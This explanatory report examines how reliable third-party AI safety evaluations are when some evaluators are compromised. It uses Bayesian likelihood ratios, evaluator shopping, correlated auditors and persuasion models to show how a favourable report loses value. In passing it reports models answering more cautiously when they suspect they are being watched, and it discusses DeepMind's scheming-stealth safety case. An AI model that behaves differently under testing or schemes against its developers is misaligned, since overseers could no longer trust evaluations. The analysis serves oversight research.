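# Reliability of third-party AI evaluation reports when some evaluators are compromised

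## What AI evaluators do and how they can be compromised

A third-party AI evaluator is anyone outside the company that built an AI model (the developer) who tests the model or reviews the developer's safety practices and reports the result. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run many tests of their own, but they also want to release and sell the models they are testing, so outsiders have reason to discount what they publish about themselves. Third-party reports are supposed to be more trustworthy. Whether they are depends on the evaluator, and evaluators often rely on developers for access to unreleased models, for money, or for their staff's next jobs.

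### What evaluators test and report

In a typical test, evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether the model can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Specialist groups such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards by looking for prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A few evaluators also examine the developer itself. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, has read a developer's unredacted safety document and publicly reported whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

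*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation in the narrow sense, which measures what a system or company does, from verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Verification is still uncommon, partly because developers' claims are often too vague to check. When the researchers surveyed the field in December 2025, they found that most outside work dealt with models, and they knew of no explicit third-party assessment of any developer's safety culture.

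Developers usually take part by choice and negotiate terms with evaluators in confidential contracts. Evaluators can also test a public model without being invited. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as partnerships, and its tests of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as done without the company's involvement. Uninvited evaluators cannot examine what the developer has not released, which includes much of the safety-relevant information.

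The public most often sees evaluators' results in a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Many system cards give little detail about method, and some mention outside evaluators without naming them. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, and several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), lists aims for a good report, including letting readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, letting other evaluators repeat it. Most readers get only a conclusion, a paragraph or two on how the evaluator reached it, and sometimes the evaluator's name.

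Customers rely on such reports when deciding whether to build on a model, as do policymakers, investors and insurers. For a hospital or a ministry, using a shared assessment is much cheaper than running its own tests. Developers use the reports too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists three purposes: confirming a developer's own findings, adding methods independent of the developer's, and bringing in expertise that the developer lacks. Sometimes developers benefit directly, as when the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A developer can learn from an evaluation even when the published version is useless to everyone else, because the developer knows how the tests went, while customers and insurers have to take the conclusion on trust.

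### Who the evaluators are, and why demand rose in 2026

Specialised non-profits do much of the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which looks for deception by models, had 15 to 20. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Transluce examines models' internal workings. Consulting and security firms, including Accenture and the defence contractor Booz Allen, have also entered the field. Governments run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose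 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Academics also evaluate models, usually with no more access than an ordinary user. Worldwide, the field consists of a few dozen organisations, with perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists in evaluating the safety of the most advanced models.

This small field became politically important in the autumn of 2026. Proposals for outside assessment had already been accumulating in state laws, federal bills and industry statements. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, surveys them. Over the summer, news broke that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Admissions of similar incidents followed. On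 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Within days Anthropic announced such an arrangement with Accenture.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, engage an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) calls these steps voluntary. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, adds that the document has no legal weight, and that the endorsement reversed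 an earlier distrust of evaluators inside the administration, whose former AI czar David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what goes on inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access for outsiders, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

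Outside reports gained weight largely because there was little else to rely on. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that few people expected swift action from Washington and that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, which left companies, consultancies and non-profits competing to become the accepted evaluators. Some White House officials and AI executives already thought the existing groups were too close to the AI companies. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A developer can use a favourable outside report to answer regulators and customers just as effectively whether or not the report is any good.

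### Compromise, error and weak tests

An evaluator is compromised if payment, pressure or dependence leads it to report what serves the developer instead of what the evidence supports. This definition applies whatever the evaluator's motives.

The most extreme case is bribery, in which an evaluator knows that the model failed but takes money to report that it passed. Fear of losing business can also influence an evaluator without any bribe, because the developer can hire somebody else next time. For this reason Brundage and colleagues think that a rule against making an auditor's pay depend on its results is necessary but insufficient. Evaluators who take no fees face similar pressure, because they need developers to let them test the next unreleased model. They are more likely to soften a sentence or leave out a finding than to invent a result. Government institutes face political pressure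 instead. Staff at CAISSI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics told AP that they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry.

Unconscious bias is one of the milder forms of compromise, and embedded evaluators are particularly suspected of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks start to see the people they audit almost as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator biased in this way could honestly say that nobody had influenced the report.

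Critics of the field worry mostly about fear and familiarity, and much less about bribery. These milder pressures are harder to deter, because the threat of punishment has little effect on people who do not know they are bending, but they probably do less damage per report. An evaluator anxious about access may still report a glaring failure and shade only the doubtful cases, so sorting evaluators into "honest" and "compromised" is a simplification, though a useful one for working out what a report is worth. Dependence gives an evaluator a motive to slant its reports but does not show that it did, so METR's disclosure that its need for access gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies is not evidence that any METR report was slanted.

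A sincere evaluator can also be wrong. Modern AI models are difficult to test, and the results may reveal little about situations that the tests did not cover, as Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR. A model could behave worse than it did in any test. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often get only days. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models that took the user for an employee of an AI lab tended to answer more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

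An honest report based on a weak test is less valuable but still useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task itself.

Honest mistakes by evaluators can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance, whereas compromise pushes results towards what the developer wants. A second evaluator with different methods has a fair chance of catching an honest mistake, but may share the first one's bias if it depends on the same developer. Weak tests also make compromise harder to detect, because an evaluator who deliberately missed a danger can plausibly blame the method.

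In practice, weak testing and dependence on AI companies overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies hold "all the bargaining power". If an evaluator accepts four days for a job that needs twenty because refusing would end the relationship, its dependence has weakened the test, even though every sentence in the resulting report may be true.

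### What a favourable report can change

Someone reading an evaluation report is in a similar position to someone buying a used car. Suppose a buyer believes, from experience with cars of that age and price, that seven in ten are sound. This is her prior belief, the one she holds before seeing any evidence about this particular car. The seller then gives her a certificate saying the car passed inspection. If she knows that the inspector passes nearly all sound cars and fails nearly all bad ones, her updated belief should be close to certainty that the car is sound. If she knows that he passes every car the seller brings him, she should stay at seven in ten, because a bad car would have come with the same certificate.

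Informativeness is how far a report should move a rational reader's belief about its subject. An honest inspector's certificate for a car is very informative and a bribed inspector's is not informative at all, even though the two may be identical. The difference depends on what each inspector would have written if the car had been bad, which the buyer cannot tell from the certificate.

The buyer's main problem is that she does not know whether her inspector is honest. Economists call this pooling, where good and bad parties look the same to the buyer and she must treat them alike. It happens twice here, because honest and bribed inspectors issue the same certificate, and sellers of sound cars and of wrecks both have one. This hurts honest inspectors and sellers, since the buyer has to trust every certificate less when some are dishonest.

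The opposite situation is separating, in which good and bad parties choose differently, so that the choice reveals which is which. Suppose one car seller lets the buyer take the car to any mechanic she likes, and another insists on his own mechanic. The buyer learns something about the cars before either is inspected. This works only if sellers of bad cars find the offer too risky to copy. If buyers never accepted the offer, every seller would make it, and buyers would learn nothing from it.

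Evaluator shopping is the practice of choosing among evaluators, or among their reports, to obtain or publish a favourable report. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed a system to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to developers. Where developers still choose their own evaluators, a reader of a favourable report is like a car buyer relying on a mechanic the seller chose. The buyer of a bad car usually finds out within months, but the dangers that AI evaluators look for may be rare, so a false assurance could stand for years before anything contradicts it. There are also far fewer evaluators than mechanics, so a reader has less of a track record to go on.

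A reader's confidence that a model is safe after a favourable report should depend on how likely they already thought the model was to be safe, what share of evaluators is compromised, and how often an honest evaluator's tests would catch an unsafe model. This applies when the compromised share is unknown and reports don't show which evaluators are compromised.

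## What a favourable report is worth when some evaluators are dishonest

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how these three things combine, and it is easiest to use with odds. A reader who thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe has odds of 1 to 1, and one who is 75% confident that it is safe has odds of 3 to 1. After reading a report, a reader multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged.

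### The value of one report

Suppose an honest evaluator passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a reader who started at even odds should become 90% confident that the model is safe. Now suppose that a share c of evaluators is compromised and passes everything. The reader cannot tell which kind of evaluator wrote the report, so she has to average over both:

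likelihood ratio of a pass = (0.9(1 − c) + c) / (0.1(1 − c) + c)

| Share compromised (c) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass, from even odds | Highest possible ratio (1/c) | Unsafe models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | no limit | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 83% | 10 | 81% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% | 5 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 2 | 45% |

A favourable report loses most of its value as evidence even when only a small share of evaluators are compromised. If one evaluator in five is compromised, a safe model's chance of a pass rises only from 90% to 92%, but an unsafe model's chance rises from 10% to 28%. How much confidence a pass justifies also depends on the reader's starting belief. The car buyer who thought seven cars in ten were sound would be 95% confident that a car was sound after a certificate from a pool of honest inspectors, 88% if a fifth of the inspectors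 were bribed, and 80% if half were.

Better testing helps only up to a point. If honest evaluators never made a mistake, every safe model would pass, and an unsafe one would pass only when its evaluator was compromised, which happens with probability c. The ratio of these two pass probabilities would be 1/c. It can't be higher, because an unsafe model always has at least a probability c of passing. With c at 20%, perfect tests would raise the ratio from 3.3 to 5, while halving c with the same tests would raise it to 4.8. However good the tests are, a reader who starts at even odds needs c to be below about 5% to be 95% confident after one report, and below about 1% to be 99% confident.

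This ceiling applies whenever people learn about evidence secondhand. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, derives it for courtroom witnesses using a "lie factor", the probability that a witness reports something that did not happen divided by the probability that he reports it when it did. However strong the evidence would be if seen directly, the ratio for a report of it cannot exceed one divided by the lie factor. In one of his examples, evidence with a ratio of 13 when seen directly has a ratio of only 3.8 when reported by a witness who tells the truth five times in six. Here c corresponds to the lie factor, because it is the chance that a model that would have failed an honest test gets a pass anyway.

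*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same formula to medical research, with a term u for the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but did so because of bias. In its example of a search for genes linked to schizophrenia, a positive result makes a link about 12 times as likely as before if there is no bias, but only 4.4 times as likely if u is 10%. Ioannidis (2007) states the ceiling as a rule of thumb that a finding can become more likely true than false only if bias is smaller than the odds before the study. For a reader who gives a model one chance in ten of being safe, or odds of 1 to 9, a single pass can raise that chance above 50% only if fewer than one evaluator in nine is compromised.

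An unfavourable report keeps its value because compromised evaluators never issue one. Whatever c is, an unsafe model is nine times as likely to fail as a safe one, so a reader who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after a fail, lower the probability that it is safe to 10%. The algebra is the same in medicine, where the table in Ioannidis (2022), *Correction*, has the factor (1 − u) in both of the cells for negative results, so it cancels. Compromised evaluators do make fails less common. If half of all models are unsafe, half of all reports are fails when every evaluator is honest, but only a quarter are when half of the evaluators are compromised. More than half of the unsafe models would then pass.

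Each pass also makes it more likely that the evaluator who gave it is compromised, because compromised evaluators give more passes. With c at 20% and even odds on the model, a pass raises that probability from 20% to 33%.

### When two evaluators report on the same model

A second evaluation can make a favourable report more credible, but how much it adds depends on whether the two evaluators could have been compromised together. In science, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) accept Ioannidis's argument that most published research findings are false, and show that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true.

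Suppose c is still 20% and two evaluators both pass a model. If one evaluator's honesty is independent of the other's, the reader can multiply the two ratios to get about 10.8, which takes her from even odds to 92% confidence that the model is safe. Now suppose both depend on one sponsor, who has either corrupted both or left both alone. A safe model gets two passes with probability 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 = 0.848, and an unsafe one with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.208. The ratio is only 4.1, which takes her to 80%, compared with 77% after a single report. Two evaluators known to be honest would have given a ratio of 81.

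Agreement also affects how far she should trust the evaluators. The second pass lowers the chance that the first evaluator is compromised from 33% to 26% if the two are unconnected, but raises it to 38% if they share a sponsor.

When evaluators share a sponsor, further passes weaken the evidence that a model is safe. A third pass lowers the ratio from 4.1 to 3.9, ten passes give 2.4, and twenty give 1.5. An honest evaluator fails a safe model one time in ten, so ten honest evaluators would all pass it only about 35% of the time, whereas ten bought evaluators would always do so. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same pattern in police line-ups. They assume that a small fraction of line-ups are biased, and that in these nearly every witness picks the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is as likely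 to be guilty as not, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They note that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned.

Suppose one evaluator passes a model and another fails it. If the evaluators are unconnected, the fail counts for more, because it has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of the model being unsafe, while the pass has a ratio of only 3.3 in favour of it being safe. A reader who began at even odds should then be 27% confident that the model is safe, and should think it 58% likely that the evaluator who passed it is compromised. If the evaluators share a sponsor, the fail proves that one of them is honest, so the other must be honest too. The pass then regains its full ratio of 9, the two reports cancel out, and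 the reader stays at 50%.

For the same reason, many modest reports from separate sources can be better evidence than one impressive report. D'Agostini compares a single item of evidence that would multiply the odds by ten billion if it were certainly genuine with ten independent items that would each multiply them by 10. The two have the same nominal strength, but no human source is reliable enough to give the single item anything like its full weight, while doubts about the sources weaken the ten smaller items only a little.

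Evaluators can also fail together without dishonesty if they use the same methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models shared so many mistakes that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did no better than its best single member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

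This matters for AI evaluation because auditors have begun to use AI agents to check other AI systems, and the checker may be built on the same model as the system it checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. Both will miss the same fault 1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, and 10% of the time if their errors always coincide. Kohli's judges imply a correlation of about 0.44, which raises the 1% to 4.9%. If the errors of the two honest evaluators in the example above were this strongly correlated, for both missed dangers and false alarms, two passes from them would be worth about 17 instead of 81. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that applying Kohli's result to audits is only indicative, since his judges were not auditing anything.

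They also propose a protocol for grading an audit's independence instead of declaring the auditor independent or not. The audit gets a mark from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The overall grade is the lowest mark. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get a 0 if it used the audited company's own model to assess the system's account of itself. If a company does not disclose what its system is built on, the mark for shared technology cannot exceed 1.

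In the paper's numerical example, an internal audit team uses an agent from the same model family as the audited agent and relies on the provider's logs. The team finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see and that the audited agent missed. It finds none in half of the fault types, because those leave no trace in such logs. The 5.9% is based on the assumptions that the checking agent catches about 10% of what the audited agent missed and that the team reports 60% of what the checking agent catches. Plausible changes to the inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the paper cautions against quoting any of its figures as a detection rate for a real system.

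In the model, an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family surfaces 8.9% of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records surfaces 51.6%. This makes shared technology look much worse than a shared employer, but only because the model assumes that the internal team still reports most of what it finds. If the team reported less than about a tenth, as a thoroughly compromised one would, the outside firm would surface more faults. The model also leaves out false alarms. Still, it is a useful reminder that a financially independent evaluator can have the same blind spots as the system under test.

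Readers usually can't check one evaluator's report against another's. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Different test settings could explain much of this, and for 96.5% of results the published record lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test. These are benchmark scores, mostly for general abilities, rather than verdicts on safety, and independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks.

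### Choosing the evaluator, or choosing the report

So far c has been the same for safe and unsafe models, as if evaluators were assigned at random. But a developer that expects to fail has more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose that developers of unsafe models hire compromised evaluators 60% of the time, and developers of safe models 10% of the time. A safe model then passes with probability 0.91 and an unsafe one with probability 0.64. The likelihood ratio of a pass is only 1.4, which raises the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 59%. If half of the models are unsafe, 35% of the evaluators hired are compromised. Had the same 35% been assigned at random, the ratio would have been 2.3. These percentages are invented, but pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide some field evidence on this kind of sorting.

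Sorting, unlike random compromise, also weakens unfavourable reports. A fail now counts 4 to 1 against the model instead of 9 to 1. It still proves that the evaluator is honest, but developers of safe models hire more honest evaluators, so having one is itself a mildly good sign. If readers could see for certain that a developer had picked an honest evaluator, that choice alone would have a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in the model's favour before any test began, as in the separating case from the used-car market. Having somebody other than the developer assign evaluators would remove the loss from sorting, but it would leave the compromised evaluators in the pool.

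Evaluator shopping can do as much harm as compromised evaluators, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer privately commissions five honest evaluators and publishes a pass if it gets one. A safe model will almost certainly get one. An unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing with each evaluator, so its chance of at least one pass in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The published pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, the same as a single report when about 31% of evaluators are compromised. The ratio would be 5.2 with two attempts and 1.5 with ten. If one evaluator in five is also compromised, independently of the others, the ratio after five attempts is only 1.2.

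Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare a cut wire with many possible tools or surfaces. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* calculates that an examiner with a false-match rate of 0.7% per comparison can make only 14 comparisons before the chance of at least one false match passes 10%. A jury that hears about the match but not the other comparisons will overestimate its strength, much like a reader who sees one published pass but not the other evaluations.

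Ioannidis's formula for several teams working on the same question gives the 2.4 directly. In a comment on his paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that having more studies increases the number of false claims but not the proportion of claims that are false. Ioannidis replies that his formula is for the probability that at least one study claims a result, and that many teams are an advantage when all of their results are available. Both points apply to AI evaluators. Commissioning five evaluators does not mislead readers if the developer publishes all five reports, since one pass and four fails would count 729 to 1 against the model. Readers are misled when the developer suppresses the fails, which confidential contracts make easy. A reader who does not know how many evaluators a developer tried cannot work out what the published pass is worth.

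A developer can also influence what a test measures before anyone runs it, and economists have separate models for sponsors who design the reports they commission.

### What the numbers depend on

It is generous to assume that honest evaluators pass 90% of safe models and only 10% of unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a clean test result is worth for harms of different frequency. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable one to one in two thousand. A clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts is then only 1.3 times as likely from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one. The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match a test with the 90% and 10% rates. Compromised evaluators hardly change the value of such a weak test. With c at 20%, the ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.2.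 When evaluators are looking for rare and catastrophic behaviour, the weakness of the test may well be a bigger problem than the dishonesty of some evaluators.

Kaur also shows why an evaluator should report how often the same attacks succeed against unsafe models and against acceptably safe ones. If skilled attackers can make 90% of both kinds misbehave, their failure to make a particular model misbehave is no evidence that it is acceptably safe. Many reports give how often attacks succeeded, but readers also need to know the success rate against acceptably safe models.

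Assuming that compromised evaluators pass everything is pessimistic. If each instead turns only some of its fails into passes, chosen at random, the value of a single pass depends on the share of fails hidden across all evaluators. If half of the evaluators each hide 40% of their fails, a fifth of all fails are hidden, and a pass is worth about 3.3, the same as if a fifth of the evaluators hid all of theirs.

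An evaluator worried about access might shade only the doubtful cases, which reduces the value of a pass less than passing everything would. Suppose that half of the fails that honest testing would give to unsafe models are glaring, and that compromised evaluators report those but pass everything else. With c at 20%, a pass is then worth 4.8. If every evaluator behaved this way, a pass would still be worth 1.8, whereas it would be worthless if every evaluator passed everything. But mild pressure could affect nearly all evaluators, and if they all shaded doubtful cases, a pass would lose about as much value as if half of them were bribed.

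The strength of unfavourable reports depends on the assumption that no evaluator dishonestly fails models. An evaluator might exaggerate dangers to get attention or to please a developer's rival. If one in ten evaluators failed every model and the rest were honest, a fail would count 4.8 to 1 against the model instead of 9 to 1. Ioannidis thought bias against positive findings was less common in medicine than bias towards them. In AI, where developers usually choose the evaluators, pressure to please the developer is probably also the more common bias, but a fail from an uninvited evaluator with its own agenda deserves some of the scrutiny given to a favourable report.

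Readers also have to estimate c. If a reader assumes that all evaluators are honest when a fifth are compromised, she will be 90% confident that a model that passes is safe. Only 77% of such models will be, so more than twice as many will be unsafe as she expects. With a single report, being unsure of c does not weaken the evidence further, because only the average matters. A reader who thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 40% should use 20%. With two passes, the uncertainty does weaken the evidence, even if the evaluators are unconnected, because two passes also make it more likely that c is 40%. The combined likelihood ratio is then 7.6, compared with 10.8 if she knew that c was 20%.

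Goodman and Greenland's more basic objection was that Ioannidis had built his conclusion into the model by reducing each study to significant or not significant and adding a bias term that weakens all evidence. The ceiling of 1/c likewise follows from treating a report as only a pass, which a compromised evaluator can issue as easily as an honest one. A report with enough detail for others to repeat the tests is harder to fake, so its author is less likely to be compromised than the average evaluator. Ioannidis replied that studies had found strong bias across many kinds of research, and that it was better to measure bias than to ignore it. Nobody can yet point to comparable measurements for AI evaluators, so the values of c used here are only illustrative.

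Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to put numbers on AI safety evidence. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. They considered using likelihood ratios but decided not to publish any, because the values would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. On the verbal scale they used instead, the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. Two of the reviewers did work through the weighing of evidence, and found that it made them examine the tests more carefully, although the results were not directly useful.

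Most readers of system cards have much less to work from than a full written argument, and Brundage and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the quality of public reporting has declined over time. Readers can calculate what a pass would be worth under various assumptions, but they have little basis for choosing among those assumptions if they don't know how often an honest test would have caught a problem, how many evaluators the developer approached or who pays the evaluators.

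## Models of commissioned reports that can be altered

A developer with some say in what an evaluator tests can pick a test that favors the developer. Economists study this problem with models of persuasion. In these models, a sponsor pays for a study to influence what a reader does, and the reader, who knows what the sponsor wants, decides how much to believe.

### Honest reports on tests the sponsor designed

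Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovered the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts everyone incriminated, which is 60% of defendants.

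The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly, but the evidence does not make her verdicts more accurate. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's evidence, she convicts all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so she is still right 70% of the time. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, just enough to raise the odds of guilt from 3:7 to even. A report can therefore be honest and change its reader's mind without improving her decisions.

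This result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or hide what the investigation finds. If he could say anything he liked without penalty, his statements would be what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert in this position whose interests partly overlap with the reader's. The expert never gives the exact truth, only a range that contains it, and under some further assumptions the reader does better as their interests become more similar.

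A prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of the truth would declare every defendant guilty, so the judge would ignore him. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study sponsors like this, who care only about what the reader does. They show that every message such a sponsor uses must serve it equally well, because otherwise it would send only the one that served it best.

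Some information can still get through. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, and he will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. It recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and a third of the time when it is bad. The lies make this recommendation less informative and leave the lawmaker exactly 75% sure, so he is indifferent between passing the reform and not, and he passes it half of the time. Both recommendations then earn the think tank 1 on average, so it has no reason to lie more often, and the lawmaker can believe it.

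### The central bank example

Most commissioned reports fall between these extremes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sponsor who publicly announces a study, including its data and methods. With probability x, the institution conducting the study reports the result as designed. Otherwise, the sponsor learns the truth and chooses the message itself. The reader sees the message but not whether the sponsor chose it. The paper calls x the sponsor's credibility. If x is 1, the model is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's, and if x is 0, it is cheap talk. For an evaluation, 1 − x corresponds to c, the share of evaluators who are compromised.

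Their main example is a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country. The firm can make a large investment, a small one or none, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the leader. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, a small one if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and none if it is less than 25% sure. With no report, it makes a small investment and expects a profit of 1/4. The leader asks the central bank for a report.

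If the central bank is fully credible, the leader's best study gives a favourable result in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. After a favourable report, the firm is 75% sure that the economy is good and makes a large investment. After an unfavourable one, it is 25% sure and makes a small investment. The two reports are equally common, so the leader's average payoff is 3/2. The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 after a favourable report and 0 after an unfavourable one, or 1/4 on average, the same as with no report.

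Now suppose x is 2/3 and the leader commissions the same study. She will issue a favourable report whenever she can tamper. Favourable reports then appear in five sixths of good economies and half of bad ones, so a firm that sees one is only 62.5% sure the economy is good and makes a small investment. The leader gets 1, no more than she would get without a report.

The leader can do better by commissioning a truthful study, so that the bank, when left alone, issues a favourable report only if the economy is good. Counting the tampered reports, the firm sees a favourable report in every good economy and a third of bad ones, so a favourable report again makes it exactly 75% sure that the economy is good. It makes a large investment after each favourable report, which is two thirds of the time, and none otherwise, so the leader gets 4/3. The firm earns 1/2 on average from each large investment,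 or 1/3 overall, which is more than it got when the bank was fully credible.

If x is even slightly below 2/3, this no longer works. The firm starts at even odds and needs odds of 3 to 1 before it makes a large investment, so a favourable report must have a likelihood ratio of at least 3. No report can have a ratio above 1/c, so once more than a third of reports are open to tampering, the firm won't make the large investment even after a perfect study. The leader's best choice is then an uninformative report, which gets her a small investment for certain.

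| Credibility (x) | Study the leader commissions | Leader's payoff | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | Favourable in 2/3 of good economies and no bad ones | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Three grades, the lowest of which proves that the economy is bad | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.67 | Reveals the truth | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 0.67 | Uninformative | 1 | 0.25 |

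The leader loses nothing as credibility falls to 3/4, because she can offset the tampering by commissioning a stricter study. Between 3/4 and 2/3 she gets 2x and the firm gets 1 − x, so the firm gains as the bank weakens. The firm therefore does best when the bank's credibility is right at the point where the leader stops providing information.

### Why tampering limits the sponsor

The leader is limited by her own ability to tamper. Suppose that one of the bank's messages earned her more than she gets when she tampers. She would send that message every time she tampered, whether the economy was good or bad. The firm would expect this and trust the message less, until it was worth no more to her than what she gets by tampering. So a sponsor can never get more from an honest message than it can get by tampering. When x falls below 2/3, the leader can no longer get a large investment by tampering,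 so an honest report of a good economy can no longer get her one either.

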